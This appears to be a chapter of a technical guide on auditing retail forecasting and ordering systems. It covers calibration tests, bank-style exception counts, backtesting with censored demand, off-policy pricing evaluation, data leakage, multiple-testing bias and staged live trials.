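Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 product-weeks, each with the system's 90% quantile for demand and the actual demand. If the system is calibrated, demand should exceed the quantile in about 100 of them. If the cases are also independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A count of 130 is more than three standard deviations above 100, and a calibrated system would produce a count that high or higher only about one time in a thousand.

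But a heatwave can push demand for 50 cold drinks above forecast in the same week. If the 1,000 cases consist of 50 products over 20 weeks, and misses in the same week have a correlation of ρ, the number of effective cases is roughly

1,000 / (1 + 49ρ).

A correlation of 0.18 is enough to leave the equivalent of only about 100 independent judgments. The standard deviation then rises to about 30 misses, so a count of 130, one standard deviation above the target, is within ordinary chance variation.

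The auditor can check whether the products' outcomes are correlated by counting the misses each week. If the cases are independent, nearly every week will have between one and nine misses out of 50. If several weeks have none and one has 25, the outcomes are correlated, and the auditor needs data from more weeks rather than more products.

Sales records can also hide misses. A shop that stocks exactly up to the 90% quantile can never record sales above it, so a check on raw sales would find no misses. The auditor should count each sell-out in that shop as a likely miss. If the shop stocked less than the quantile and sold out, nobody knows whether demand reached it, and the auditor should report the number of such cases.

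### What banks do with the count

Banks have long faced a version of this problem. Each day a bank forecasts a trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and it counts each day with a worse loss as an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so the bank should have two or three exceptions a year.

The best-known test for such counts comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how well the stated rate explains the count with how well the best-fitting rate does. For x exceptions in n days and a stated rate of p, the statistic is

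LR = 2 ln { [(x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n−x)] / [p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)] }.

If the stated rate is right, LR should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Over 250 days at a 1% rate, seven exceptions give an LR of 5.5, which counts as a failure. Zero exceptions give 5.0 and also fail, because a bank with none has probably overstated its risk. The 130 misses in 1,000 product-weeks give 9.2. But the formula assumes independent cases, which the drinks forecaster's are not, so the test would reject its stated rate too readily.

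Bank supervisors use a simpler count with three zones. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, a model with up to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber (or yellow) zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The multiplier in the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.7 to 1.92 through the amber zone, and reaches 2 in the red zone. Supervisors may also forbid the use of a model in the red zone.

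The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why a single cut-off is not enough. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models. They would also accept 12.8% of models whose forecasts hold on only 97% of days instead of 99%. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4% but accept 37.5% of those faulty models. In the amber zone, supervisors therefore ask for more evidence about the model before they act.

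Two of the Basel rules would suit a retailer well. The first counts a day with missing figures as an exception, so a bank has no incentive to lose inconvenient data. The second requires the bank to document and explain every exception. The explanation can refer to that day's market events, so a company can often give one even if nobody can explain the network. A retailer would also need to set a minimum number of exceptions, because the Basel zones never penalise a bank for having too few, and a retailer whose quantiles are too high ends up with unsold stock.

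### Errors that cancel out

The overall miss rate can be correct even when the forecasts for particular products are badly wrong. Suppose four-fifths of a shop's demand forecasts are for tinned soup and the rest are for Halloween costumes. If demand never exceeds the forecast 90% quantile for soup but exceeds it half the time for costumes, the overall miss rate is exactly 10%, as it should be for a 90% quantile.

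*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured how common this is. Time series foundation models are networks trained on many kinds of data recorded over time, such as sales, traffic and weather, and can forecast a new series without further training. The study ran 14 of them on 55 datasets and compared stated coverage with actual coverage at nine levels, from the 10% to the 90% quantile. With all forecasts pooled, the average gap ranged from about 5 percentage points for the best model to 15 for the worst, Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained the outcome only 40% of the time. Scoring each step into the future separately increased the gap by 40% on average, because errors at short and long range had cancelled out in the pooled results.

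Errors also depended on the size of the forecast. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic jams, 29% of road speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models had looked well calibrated overall. Other models and datasets showed the same tendency, in which high forecasts were too high and low ones too low. In a shop, this pattern would lead the system to over-order the products it orders in the largest quantities, so an auditor should group cases by forecast size as well as by product.

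Multicalibration, which means calibration across many overlapping groups at once, takes a lot of data to check. In a group of 50 cases judged with 90% confidence, a calibrated machine should miss five on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so an auditor can't reliably tell a true miss rate of 10% from one of 15%. An auditor who tests 200 groups at the 5% significance level should also expect about ten false alarms, and it is wise to choose the groups before looking at the results.

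An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), reported more favourable results. It compared five foundation models with two established methods on six datasets. One was the M5 collection of retail sales, from which it used 70 daily series for more than 62,000 forecasts. The foundation models' average gap was near or below 5 points on every dataset except patent counts, and they were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. However, two of the five had been trained on M5 data. The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest, because both found gaps of about 5 points for Chronos-Bolt and TiRex. The later study's worst results came from models that *Beyond Accuracy* didn't test.

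Adler and colleagues tested models that make long-range forecasts by forecasting a short stretch, treating that forecast as real data, and continuing from there. Every model they tested this way was overconfident, and more so when the stretches were short. This matters when ordering a product that takes three months to arrive from the factory.

*t₀* reports that pooled coverage over 97 forecasting tasks was within 1.4 points of the target at all eleven levels checked. This is impressive, but pooled figures are the most likely to hide errors in opposite directions.

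### Corrections and their limits

A company can often repair calibration without retraining the model, and conformal prediction is a popular way to do it. Suppose a system produces a single demand forecast for each product. The company sets aside 99 past cases that the system didn't train on and subtracts the forecast from actual demand in each. It sorts these errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 13 units. It then adds 13 to every new forecast and uses the result as the 90% quantile.

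This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, which makes the method attractive for a system that nobody understands.

The guarantee is only an average over all cases, so it can hold despite the results for the soup and the costumes. It fails when the new case does not come from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 units, which gives a margin of about 13. If a new fashion raises demand by 10 units before the model catches up, demand will stay within the margin only about 61% of the time, and the buyer could not tell this from the forecast.

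A related correction relabels a model's quantiles to match its past coverage. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, it raised the coverage of one model's 90% intervals for Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%. Across all models, it reduced the pooled error by 67% when the researchers drew the correction data at random from the whole period, but by 37% when they used only the earliest data and tested on later data, as a company would have to. An auditor should therefore disregard a vendor's calibration figures if they come from a random split. The correction hardly changed errors specific to large or small forecasts, because it moved all forecasts in the same way.

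Some newer methods adjust the margin after each outcome and can guarantee the right long-run miss rate even when demand shifts. But a system could meet that guarantee by giving an absurdly high quantile nine times out of ten and an absurdly low one the tenth time. As with Foster and Vohra's forecaster, achieving the right miss rate doesn't prove that the system can predict demand.

### Language models that say how sure they are

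Most demand-forecasting models are penalized during training for inaccurate probabilities. But a language model that writes "I am 90% confident" generates that statement the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

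Small models' stated confidence matches their accuracy very poorly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy across different wordings of the same questions. In the cases that yielded usable answers, confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 15.7% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 78 points. The probabilities it assigned internally to the words of its answer were still off by 50 points.

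Larger models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester. Several others had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

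*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used a task closer to tacit judgment than answering questions with known answers. Six frontier models had to guess an author's age from writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or higher for wrong answers. Some models consistently sounded more confident than others, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered. This is a single task, and a model might do better at forecasting sales, but a company that lets a language model set prices has no reason to assume so until it has checked.

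An auditor can sometimes make a language model's stated confidence useful by relabelling it, but only if the confidence varies with accuracy. If a model says 95% every time and is right 70% of the time, the auditor can read 95% as 70%. The corrected figure is calibrated, but it is the same for every answer, so a manager can't use it to decide which answers to review.

### What to put in a calibration report

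A company should store each forecast before the outcome is known, so that nobody can revise it later. Its report should give separate results for each horizon (how far ahead the system was forecasting) and each product segment. It should also state the effective number of cases alongside the raw count, and how many outcomes are missing or uncertain because stock ran out. The report should include a measure of sharpness (how narrow the forecasts are). One simple choice is the gap between the median forecast and the 90% quantile, as a share of the median. Comparing the system's pinball loss with that of a simple baseline shows whether that narrowness reflects any skill.

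Results for extreme quantiles need their own column because a retailer that loses a lot of money on shortages may order at the 99% level, where misses are rare and errors are costly. The figures in this example are invented.

| Segment and horizon | Cases | Effective cases | Demand above 90% quantile | Demand above 99% quantile | Gap from median to 90% quantile | Pinball loss relative to last year's sales |
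|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, 1 week ahead | 5,000 | 800 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Soup, 8 weeks ahead | 4,600 | 300 | 10.5% | 2.5% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Costumes, 8 weeks ahead | 400 | 20 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 90% | 1.05 |

Pooled, these forecasts have a miss rate of 10.1% at the 90% level, very close to the expected 10%. The one-week soup forecasts are as well calibrated as this suggests. The eight-week ones are also fine at the 90% level, but demand exceeds their 99% quantile two and a half times as often as it should. With 300 effective cases, this is unlikely to be chance. A buyer could use the eight-week forecasts for ordinary orders but should not rely on them to prevent rare shortages.

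The miss rate for costumes is double the target, but with 20 effective cases that is only 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the data can't show whether the costume quantiles are calibrated. The data do suggest that the system forecasts costumes slightly worse than last year's sales would. The company therefore has little reason to use the system for costumes while it collects data from more Halloweens.

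## Testing a decision policy on past data

A policy can place bad orders even when its demand forecast is good, because it still has to turn the forecast into a quantity, and each order changes how much stock the shop holds when the next one is due. A backtest evaluates the orders themselves by running the policy on past data that it was not trained on. This takes few resources and puts no sales at risk, but it assumes that the recorded events would have happened in the same way under the new policy. That assumption is often close to true for ordering but usually false for pricing.

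### Rerunning history with different orders

Suppose a shop starts with 100 units and each order arrives a week later. Customers want 80 units in the first week, 130 in the second and 90 in the third. Under the old policy, the shop orders 100 units every week. In the first week it sells 80 units and keeps 20. In the second it receives 100 more, sells all 120 and turns away customers who wanted another ten. In the third it sells 90 of its 100 units, for a total of 290 over the three weeks.

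A new policy would have ordered 120 units in the first week and 80 in the second. The shop would then have had 140 units in the second week and sold 130 of them. With the 10 left over, it would have had 90 units in the third week and sold them all. Total sales would have been 300 units, with the same 200 units delivered. An auditor can work this out without knowing why the policy chose 120.

The calculation holds demand, prices and lead times (the delay between order and delivery) fixed. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) note in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* that inventory researchers usually assume orders do not affect demand or lead times. Under that assumption, the calculation only has to add deliveries to stock and subtract sales. The assumption is reasonable for a chain reordering batteries, but weaker where a full shelf attracts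 buyers, where customers who cannot find one brand buy another, or where a very large order makes the supplier late.

Alvo and colleagues also tested networks trained by replay on simplified inventory problems for which mathematicians have worked out the lowest achievable cost, or a limit on it. In four such settings, the networks came within 0.35% of that figure on average. An auditor could ask a company to run its own training software on the same problems, and a poor score would reveal a fault before anyone turned to real data.

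### Amazon's simulator

In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues built a replay from weekly records of 80,000 products sold between April 2017 and August 2019. They trained neural networks on the first 104 weeks and tested them on the last 19. Alibaba trained its ordering network in a similar way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that case as a full-scale deployment.

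Each week, the policy receives a product's past demand, page views, price, cost, current stock and incoming orders, along with the distance to public holidays. It returns an order quantity. The simulator updates the stock and calculates

reward = price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × units ordered.

The simulator treats prices as outside the policy's control because large retailers often change them to match competitors. Lead times are harder to replay because the records contain them only for weeks when somebody placed an order, so the simulator draws them from a forecast.

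Someone also has to decide what leftover stock is worth when the replay ends. A network trained with that value set to zero learns to order less, while one trained with a high supplier buyback price learns to order more. Madeka and colleagues used zero in their tests and found that other values made no substantial difference. An auditor should ask for the same comparison, especially when the test period is short.

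### Demand that nobody recorded

The shop in the example could not have known that customers wanted 130 units in the second week, because its till recorded only the 120 it sold. If the auditor replays the new policy against recorded sales, the policy sells 290 units, the same number as the old one, and its advantage disappears. Demand that goes unrecorded because a product is out of stock is called censored demand. Ignoring it biases a replay against policies that order more.

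Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, using hourly records from 898 grocery stores in 18 Chinese cities. Forecasts based on uncorrected sales understated demand by 7.37%. Filling the gaps with an average hour's sales would give the wrong answer, because stockouts were far from random. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m., and rain made shortages more likely. Wang and colleagues also note that widely used public datasets do not mark stockouts. One of these is M5, the retail dataset that Adler's team used to test calibration.

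An online retailer has an extra clue, because people still visit the page of a product that has sold out. Madeka and colleagues used those visits to repair the demand record:

estimated demand = sales while in stock + conversion rate × page views while out of stock.

If 1,000 views of an available product lead to 50 sales, the conversion rate is 5%. Another 400 views while the product is out of stock then add 20 units to estimated demand. This estimate assumes that those visitors were as likely to buy as the others. Some of the 400 views may have come from the same shopper checking back every morning, in which case the estimate is too high.

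An auditor can test such a repair by hiding sales from periods when the product was in stock and checking how closely the method recovers them. Wang and colleagues did this, arranging the hidden periods to resemble real stockouts. The test is still imperfect, since products often sell out because demand is unusual.

### How far off a replay can be

Even a perfect simulator covers a limited number of products. Madeka and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Let J be the total reward per product that a policy would earn on average, and Ĵ its average in the replay. With probability greater than 1 − δ, every policy on a list satisfies

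|J − Ĵ| ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) × T × √[log(2|Θ|/δ) / (2|A|)].

Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest rewards one product can bring in a week, and T is the number of weeks. |Θ| is the number of policies on the list, |A| is the number of products, and the logarithm is natural. For 80,000 independent products, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.008.

For example, suppose weekly rewards range from −$50 to $150 and average $20, so a product earns $380 on average over 19 weeks. The replay's average is then off by at most about $31, or 8%.

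The square root grows slowly with the number of candidate policies, reaching only about 0.010 for a list of a million. But training a neural network amounts to searching a far longer list. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the square root would be about 12, and any value above 1 makes the bound useless. The bound is therefore better suited to comparing a few finished networks on weeks that none of them trained on.

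The possible error grows much more when products rise and fall together. By the effective-cases formula used for the cold drinks, a correlation of only 0.0012 between every pair of products makes 80,000 products equivalent to about 800. This raises the square root to about 0.08 and the possible error in the example to about $309 per product, or 81% of the average reward. The calculation is rough because the proof requires independence. Adding more products barely helps, because at that correlation the effective number cannot rise much above 800. Amazon's 19 test weeks also ran from about April to August, so they could not show how the networks would handle Christmas, no matter how many products the test covered.

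Repaired demand adds another source of error. With J̃ as the replay's average when it uses estimates for missing data, the limit becomes

|J − J̃| ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) × T × (ε + √[log(2|Θ|/δ) / (2|A|)]).

Here ε measures the error in the repair method's probabilities for the missing values. The error for each product is the largest difference between the method's probability for any event and the true probability, and ε is the average over products. Unlike the square root, ε doesn't shrink as the company adds products. An ε of 0.05 would be about six times as large as the square root for 80,000 independent products. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true values are missing from the records.

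### Replay results and trial results

Madeka and colleagues compared their network with a newsvendor rule, which orders enough stock to reach a target that balances the costs of shortages and leftovers. They scored each policy as a percentage of what an oracle with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. When every policy began with the stock the newsvendor rule would have left, the network scored 79.3 and the newsvendor rule 65.5. They call this a 23% improvement, though 79.3 is only 21% higher than 65.5.

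However, the newsvendor rule with a simple adjustment for delivery times scored 74.3, and the network beat that by only 7%. An auditor should ask for a comparison with the best simple rule available, because any network looks better against a weak baseline.

The team then ran a randomized trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Stock of the products the network managed was about 12% lower, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. Holding less stock without losing revenue is useful, so the trial supports the network, but it does not confirm the 23% gain. A later Amazon paper by Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, reports that the same trial found no detectable change in reward. The network ordered 31% more than the existing system in the trial, although it had ordered less than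 the other practical policies in the replay.

This may be partly because the simulator assumed suppliers would deliver every order in full and in a single shipment. Real suppliers may send 75 units of an order for 100, or spread the order over several weeks. Andaz and colleagues trained a model to predict such deliveries, added it to the simulator, and trained a new network in the updated simulator. They then ran two more live trials.

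| Network | Gain in reward in replay | Gain in reward in live trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, original simulator | 21% to 23% | None detectable |
| Network trained with full deliveries, tested in the revised simulator | 9.6% | Same trial as above |
| Network trained with partial deliveries, tested in the revised simulator | 17.8% | 3.5% and 2.7% |

The replay of the newest network correctly indicated an improvement, but the gain it showed was five to seven times as large as the gains in the live trials. Simulator error may not explain the whole gap, because the replays and trials covered different periods and Amazon's existing system may have been harder to beat than the newsvendor rule used in the replay. Still, a company that based its budget on the replay would have expected far too large a gain.

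### When the simulator picks the wrong winner

Madeka and colleagues warn that a systematic error in a simulator can make a comparison between policies worthless, even when every policy is tested under the same error. Partial deliveries are one example.

Suppose a product costs 6 and sells for 10, customers want 100 units, and leftovers are worthless. One policy orders 100 units and another orders 120. If the supplier delivers in full, the smaller order earns 400 and the larger one 280. But if the supplier delivers only 75% of each order and charges only for what it delivers, the smaller order earns 300 and the larger one 360. A simulator that assumes full deliveries would then rank the wrong policy first, even with perfect demand data.

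They recommend constantly calibrating the simulator against reality. The company can start by replaying the policy it actually used and comparing the simulated stock with the recorded stock. It can count the weeks in which actual stock fell outside the simulator's predicted range, much as a bank counts exceptions to its loss forecasts. If the simulator cannot reproduce the old policy's results, nobody should trust its predictions for a new policy.

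Passing that test is not enough, because a new policy may place orders unlike any in the records. To check for this, Andaz and colleagues compared the delivery model's errors under the new and old policies in their third trial and found little difference. This result supports the simulator's delivery model but not its treatment of demand.

Test results can also depend on the software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same investment strategy can produce materially different results in different backtesting programs, even after passing every test for overfitting. Running an ordering policy through a second simulator written by different people would expose some errors caused by the software.

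### Why pricing is harder

An ordering replay can treat demand as fixed. If a pricing replay did the same, a shop that sold 100 units at 10 would appear to double its revenue by charging 20, and the highest price on the list would always look best. An auditor therefore has to estimate how much customers would have bought at prices they did not see.

This is a problem of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would have performed, using data gathered under another. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) describes two basic approaches. One, the direct method, fits a model of how demand depends on price and uses it to predict the new policy's profit. But like the system that compared the two coats, the model may learn that low prices cause low sales. Choosing the price with the highest predicted profit makes the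 problem worse, because it tends to select prices whose profit the model overestimates.

The other approach is inverse-propensity weighting, which uses only the cases where the old policy happened to charge what the new one would have charged. It divides the reward in each such case by the probability that the old policy would charge that price:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum of [reward / probability of that price], over the matching cases.

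Suppose a shop shows 1,000 customers a product that costs the shop 6. Its software offers each customer a price of 9 with 20% probability and 10 otherwise. By chance, 220 customers see 9, and 99 of them buy, for a total profit of 297. To estimate the profit from charging everyone 9, the auditor divides 297 by 0.2, which gives 1,485, or 1.485 per customer.

That is probably too high, because slightly more customers saw 9 than the expected 200. If everyone were charged the same price, the auditor could divide 297 by 220 and get 1.35. The weights are needed when the new policy charges customers different prices, because the matching cases then have different probabilities.

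A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted cases only to correct the model's errors:

estimated value = average model prediction + (1/n) × sum of [(reward − prediction) / probability of that price], over the matching cases.

Suppose the model predicts a profit of 1.50 per customer at a price of 9. For the 220 customers who saw that price, it predicts a total of 330, but they brought in 297, a shortfall of 33. Dividing the shortfall by 0.2 gives 165, or 0.165 per customer across all 1,000 customers. Subtracting this from 1.50 gives a corrected estimate of 1.335, which is much closer to 1.35 than either the model's 1.50 or the weighted estimate of 1.485.

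The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's bias on average. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

#### What the old prices must contain

Weighting cannot help if the old policy never charged the new price. If it rarely charged that price, the estimate is unstable. When the shop offers 20% of its 1,000 customers a price of 9, one extra purchase at that price raises the weighted estimate by 0.015 per customer. When it offers only 1% of them that price, one extra purchase raises the estimate by 0.30.

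Pricing software that always charges the price it estimates to be best produces no random variation in price that auditors could use. A company that wants to audit its pricing later should therefore vary some prices at random now and record the probability of each price it could have charged. Günther and colleagues note that an insurer could run one such experiment and use the results to evaluate any number of pricing rules, provided it kept some data aside for the final estimate. They also show how to use results from nearby prices to improve the estimates if profit changes smoothly with price. They tested their methods on simulated travel insurance customers, which shows that the mathematics works but not how well the methods would perform in a real market.

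A pricing policy is even harder to test over many weeks. If the old price matched the new policy's price half the time, independently each week, only one product in 524,288 would match for 19 weeks in a row. Replaying ordering decisions avoids this problem because the same demand record works for every policy.

These estimates also treat each sale separately, so they don't account for rivals responding to a price cut or customers learning to wait for discounts. An estimate from last year's customers may not hold for this year's. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) notes that most off-policy methods are not robust to distribution shift, where new cases differ from the old ones, and develops a pricing method intended to handle it.

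### Moving stock changes later shipments

Logistics falls between ordering and pricing in how well past data can test a policy. A company can replay its past customers' locations, but how it can serve those customers depends on where it earlier chose to put stock.

*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai et al., 2025) gives an example from Amazon's work on this problem. Suppose the company holds ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, and four Los Angeles customers place orders. It ships all four units from New York at high cost and has six left there. If it had put five units in each city, it could have served the customers locally, leaving five units in New York and one in Los Angeles. The two arrangements lead to different choices the following week, but the records contain only the arrangement the company used.

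Placement can also change demand, because customers are more likely to buy when the site promises faster delivery. Moving one product can change the cost of shipping another, because packing two items in one box saves so much that Amazon's system often plans for it. A replay that runs each product separately would miss this effect.

Savorgnan and colleagues propose replaying every past visit to a product page. Amazon's own software would calculate the delivery promise under the new stock arrangement, a statistical model would predict whether the visitor buys, and the real shipping software would choose a warehouse.

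The purchase model reuses what each visitor actually did, because redrawing every purchase from scratch would add noise unrelated to the policy. Suppose 20% of visitors who saw a two-day promise ordered with two-day delivery. With a one-day promise, 15% would choose one-day delivery and another 15% would choose two-day. The replay assigns each visitor a random number between 0 and 1, with the two-day buyers getting numbers below 0.20. Under the one-day promise, a number below 0.15 leads to a one-day order and a number from 0.15 to 0.30 leads to a two-day order. Everyone who bought before therefore buys again, with a 75% chance of choosing one-day delivery.

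This replay is too slow and costly for training a network, so the team trained a faster model to predict which warehouses ship the goods and at what cost. They tested it on 50,000 products over the first half of 2024. For units shipped from each warehouse, the model's median forecast had about a fifth of the error of a rule that always ships from the closest warehouse with stock. But Amazon's existing policies had placed the stock in all of these cases. The paper proposes using the full replay to check the model on unfamiliar arrangements but reports no results from such a check. An auditor could reasonably rely on the model for small changes in placement, but not for a plan that moves half the stock across the country.

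### Information from the future

A backtest can fail even with a perfect simulator if the policy receives information that did not exist when it would have made the decision. This problem, called data leakage, often looks harmless. For example, a sales figure may include returns that the shop processed a month later, or the list of promotions may include one that a manager added at the last minute.

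Wang and colleagues treat the coming week's weather as known when they forecast demand, because a shop can get a weather forecast. But a replay that uses the recorded weather instead of the forecast available at the time gives the policy a perfect forecast, and this error is easy to miss. The choice of products can also leak information. A replay limited to products still on sale today leaves out the failures, which a bad policy would have overstocked.

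In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) tested whether statistical tests would catch an extreme leak by giving a trading strategy the next day's share returns. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by how much the return fluctuates. Over the period used for development, holding a broad set of shares had a ratio of 1.15, while the leaking strategy had a ratio of 35. On later data that nobody had used to design it, the leaking strategy's ratio was more than 50. It also got a perfect score on a test that corrects for the number of strategies tried. The later data did not expose the leak because the strategy received the next day's returns there too.

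Gencay made leaking inputs unavailable to the software that designs strategies, instead of telling it not to use them. A retailer can do something similar by recording the date each figure became available and giving the policy only the figures available at the time of each order. An auditor can then pick a date, scramble all the data that became available after that date and rerun the replay. If any earlier order changes, the policy had access to later data.

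### The best of many backtests

Suppose a company tests 100 ordering policies that are all equally good. Each backtest has a random error with a standard deviation of 2% of profit. If the errors are independent, the winner will look about 5% better than average by luck. With ten policies the figure is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is about 6.5%. If the company then adopts the winner, it won't get this extra profit.

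*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proved that an impressive backtest is easy to get after trying relatively few versions of a strategy. According to the paper, analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot tell how much of a result is due to the search. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reproduced the effect with pure noise. The best strategy's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies tried. On fresh data, that strategy did no better than chance, regardless of how many had been tried.

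AI agents make this problem worse because they can run many backtests before a person sees any result. Gencay had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, design 100 trading strategies. The best of 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, but this result fell short of the usual standard of evidence after a correction for the number of trials. On the next four years of data, the strategy's ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7%, while holding the shares returned 40.8%. The winner of a search with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, lost money on later data, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the first failure.

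Shops have some advantages over traders when they backtest a policy. Their customers do not stop buying milk on Fridays because someone has noticed the pattern. A chain can also test a policy on thousands of products at once, which reduces the random error in each backtest, though less so if sales of those products rise and fall together. But choosing the policy with the best backtest still biases the result, and an auditor cannot correct for that bias without knowing how many policies the chain tried.

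The software should therefore record every backtest automatically, including abandoned ones. Gencay notes that a single hypothesis written down in advance needs almost no correction, while a wide search needs a large one. The company should also keep its most recent weeks of data out of the search and test only the final choice on them. If the result disappoints and engineers change the policy, those weeks have become part of the search, and the next final test needs newer data.

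## Live trials and staged rollout

A backtest can't show how suppliers, customers and staff will react to a new policy's orders. To learn that, a company has to place some of them. It can limit the risk by first running the policy silently, without placing its orders, and then trying it on a small random set of products. If the results are good, it can extend the policy to most of the range while keeping a random group of products on the old policy.

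### From silent running to a permanent holdout

In silent running, the new policy receives live data and calculates an order, but the company still sends the supplier the old system's order. Data leakage is impossible at this stage because the outcomes don't exist yet. Silent running also exposes faults that tidy historical data may not show, such as a stock figure that arrives an hour late or an order for 40,000 units caused by a misplaced decimal point. An auditor can score the policy's demand forecasts as sales come in.

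The orders a new policy proposes during silent running are a poor guide to what it would order if it were in charge. Suppose a product sells 100 units a week and deliveries arrive at once. Each week the old policy tops the stock up to 130 units, while the new one would top it up to 150. Stock falls to 30 by the end of every week, so the old policy orders 100 and the new one proposes 120. Over ten weeks the proposals add up to 1,200 units. If the new policy were in charge, it would order 120 once and then 100 a week, for a total of 1,020. Silent running also can't show whether customers would have bought any of the extra stock.

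A randomized trial can. A computer picks at random which products move to the new policy, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n products is

σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of profit across products. If σ is half the average profit and each group has 1,000 products, the standard error is about 2.2% of average profit. A trial has a good chance (80%) of detecting a true gain only if the gain is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 6%. To detect a gain of 3%, roughly what Amazon found in its later live trials, each group would need about 4,400 products. Comparing each product with its own past profit can reduce σ, but products that rise and fall together push the required number back up.

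The trial also has to last long enough for shortages to appear. A policy that orders too little looks good at first because it uses up stock left over from the old one, which lowers storage costs immediately and empties the shelves only later. The company should therefore start measuring results only after that stock and the old policy's last deliveries are gone.

Wider release reveals problems of scale. A supplier that can easily send a few extra cases for the products in a trial may not be able to do so for the whole range, and a warehouse that had room for the trial's extra stock may fill up. The comparison with the old policy also gets weaker as fewer products remain on it. A company can preserve the comparison for a while by switching products in steps and choosing at random which ones go next.

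A permanent holdout lets the comparison continue indefinitely. Suppose a company with 100,000 products keeps a random 5% on the old policy. With the same σ, the standard error is about 0.7%, so the company could detect a change in profit of about 2%. If the new policy earns 3% more per product, the holdout costs about 0.15% of total profit. The company can then see whether the gain lasts after a retraining or a change in taste, since both groups face the same market conditions. But if nobody updates the old policy's data, that policy will get worse and make the new one look better than it is. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both policies share.

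### When products in a trial compete

Randomization alone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a shop sells two brands of batteries, 100 packs of each a week, and puts one brand on a new ordering policy. The policy keeps that brand better stocked, so ten customers a week switch to it from the other brand. The shop now sells 110 packs of one brand and 90 of the other, and the trial shows a 22% advantage for the new policy. But total sales are still 200 packs, and extending the policy to both brands wouldn't increase them.

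Statisticians call it interference when one product's treatment affects another product's result. Interference can also hide a real gain. If reliable stock of one brand brings more battery buyers into the shop, some will buy the other brand too, and the gap between the groups will shrink. Products can interfere without sharing customers, for instance when larger orders for the treated products take up warehouse space the others need.

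One remedy is to randomize clusters of products. The shop puts all its batteries on the new policy or none of them, so customers who switch brands stay within the same group. Sales records from past stockouts can help it choose the clusters, because they show what people bought instead. Clustering makes the trial less precise. If 10,000 products form 500 clusters of 20 and results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the trial is only as precise as one with about 3,400 independent products. The clusters also won't be perfectly separate, since a shopper who finds no strawberries may buy ice cream.

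Clusters don't help much when every product shares the same warehouse or delivery fleet. The company can then switch a whole region between the two policies, choosing one at random for each period. This design, known as a switchback, suits delivery routing well because most of one day's routes have no effect on the next day's.

Alternating between two policies works less well for ordering, because stock bought under one policy is still on the shelf when the other begins. If the leftover stock affects results for two weeks and the company switches every four, it has to discard half the data. A 24-week trial in one region would leave six periods and 12 usable weeks. Running the trial in ten regions, each with its own random schedule, would give 60 periods, though a national heatwave would still affect all ten.

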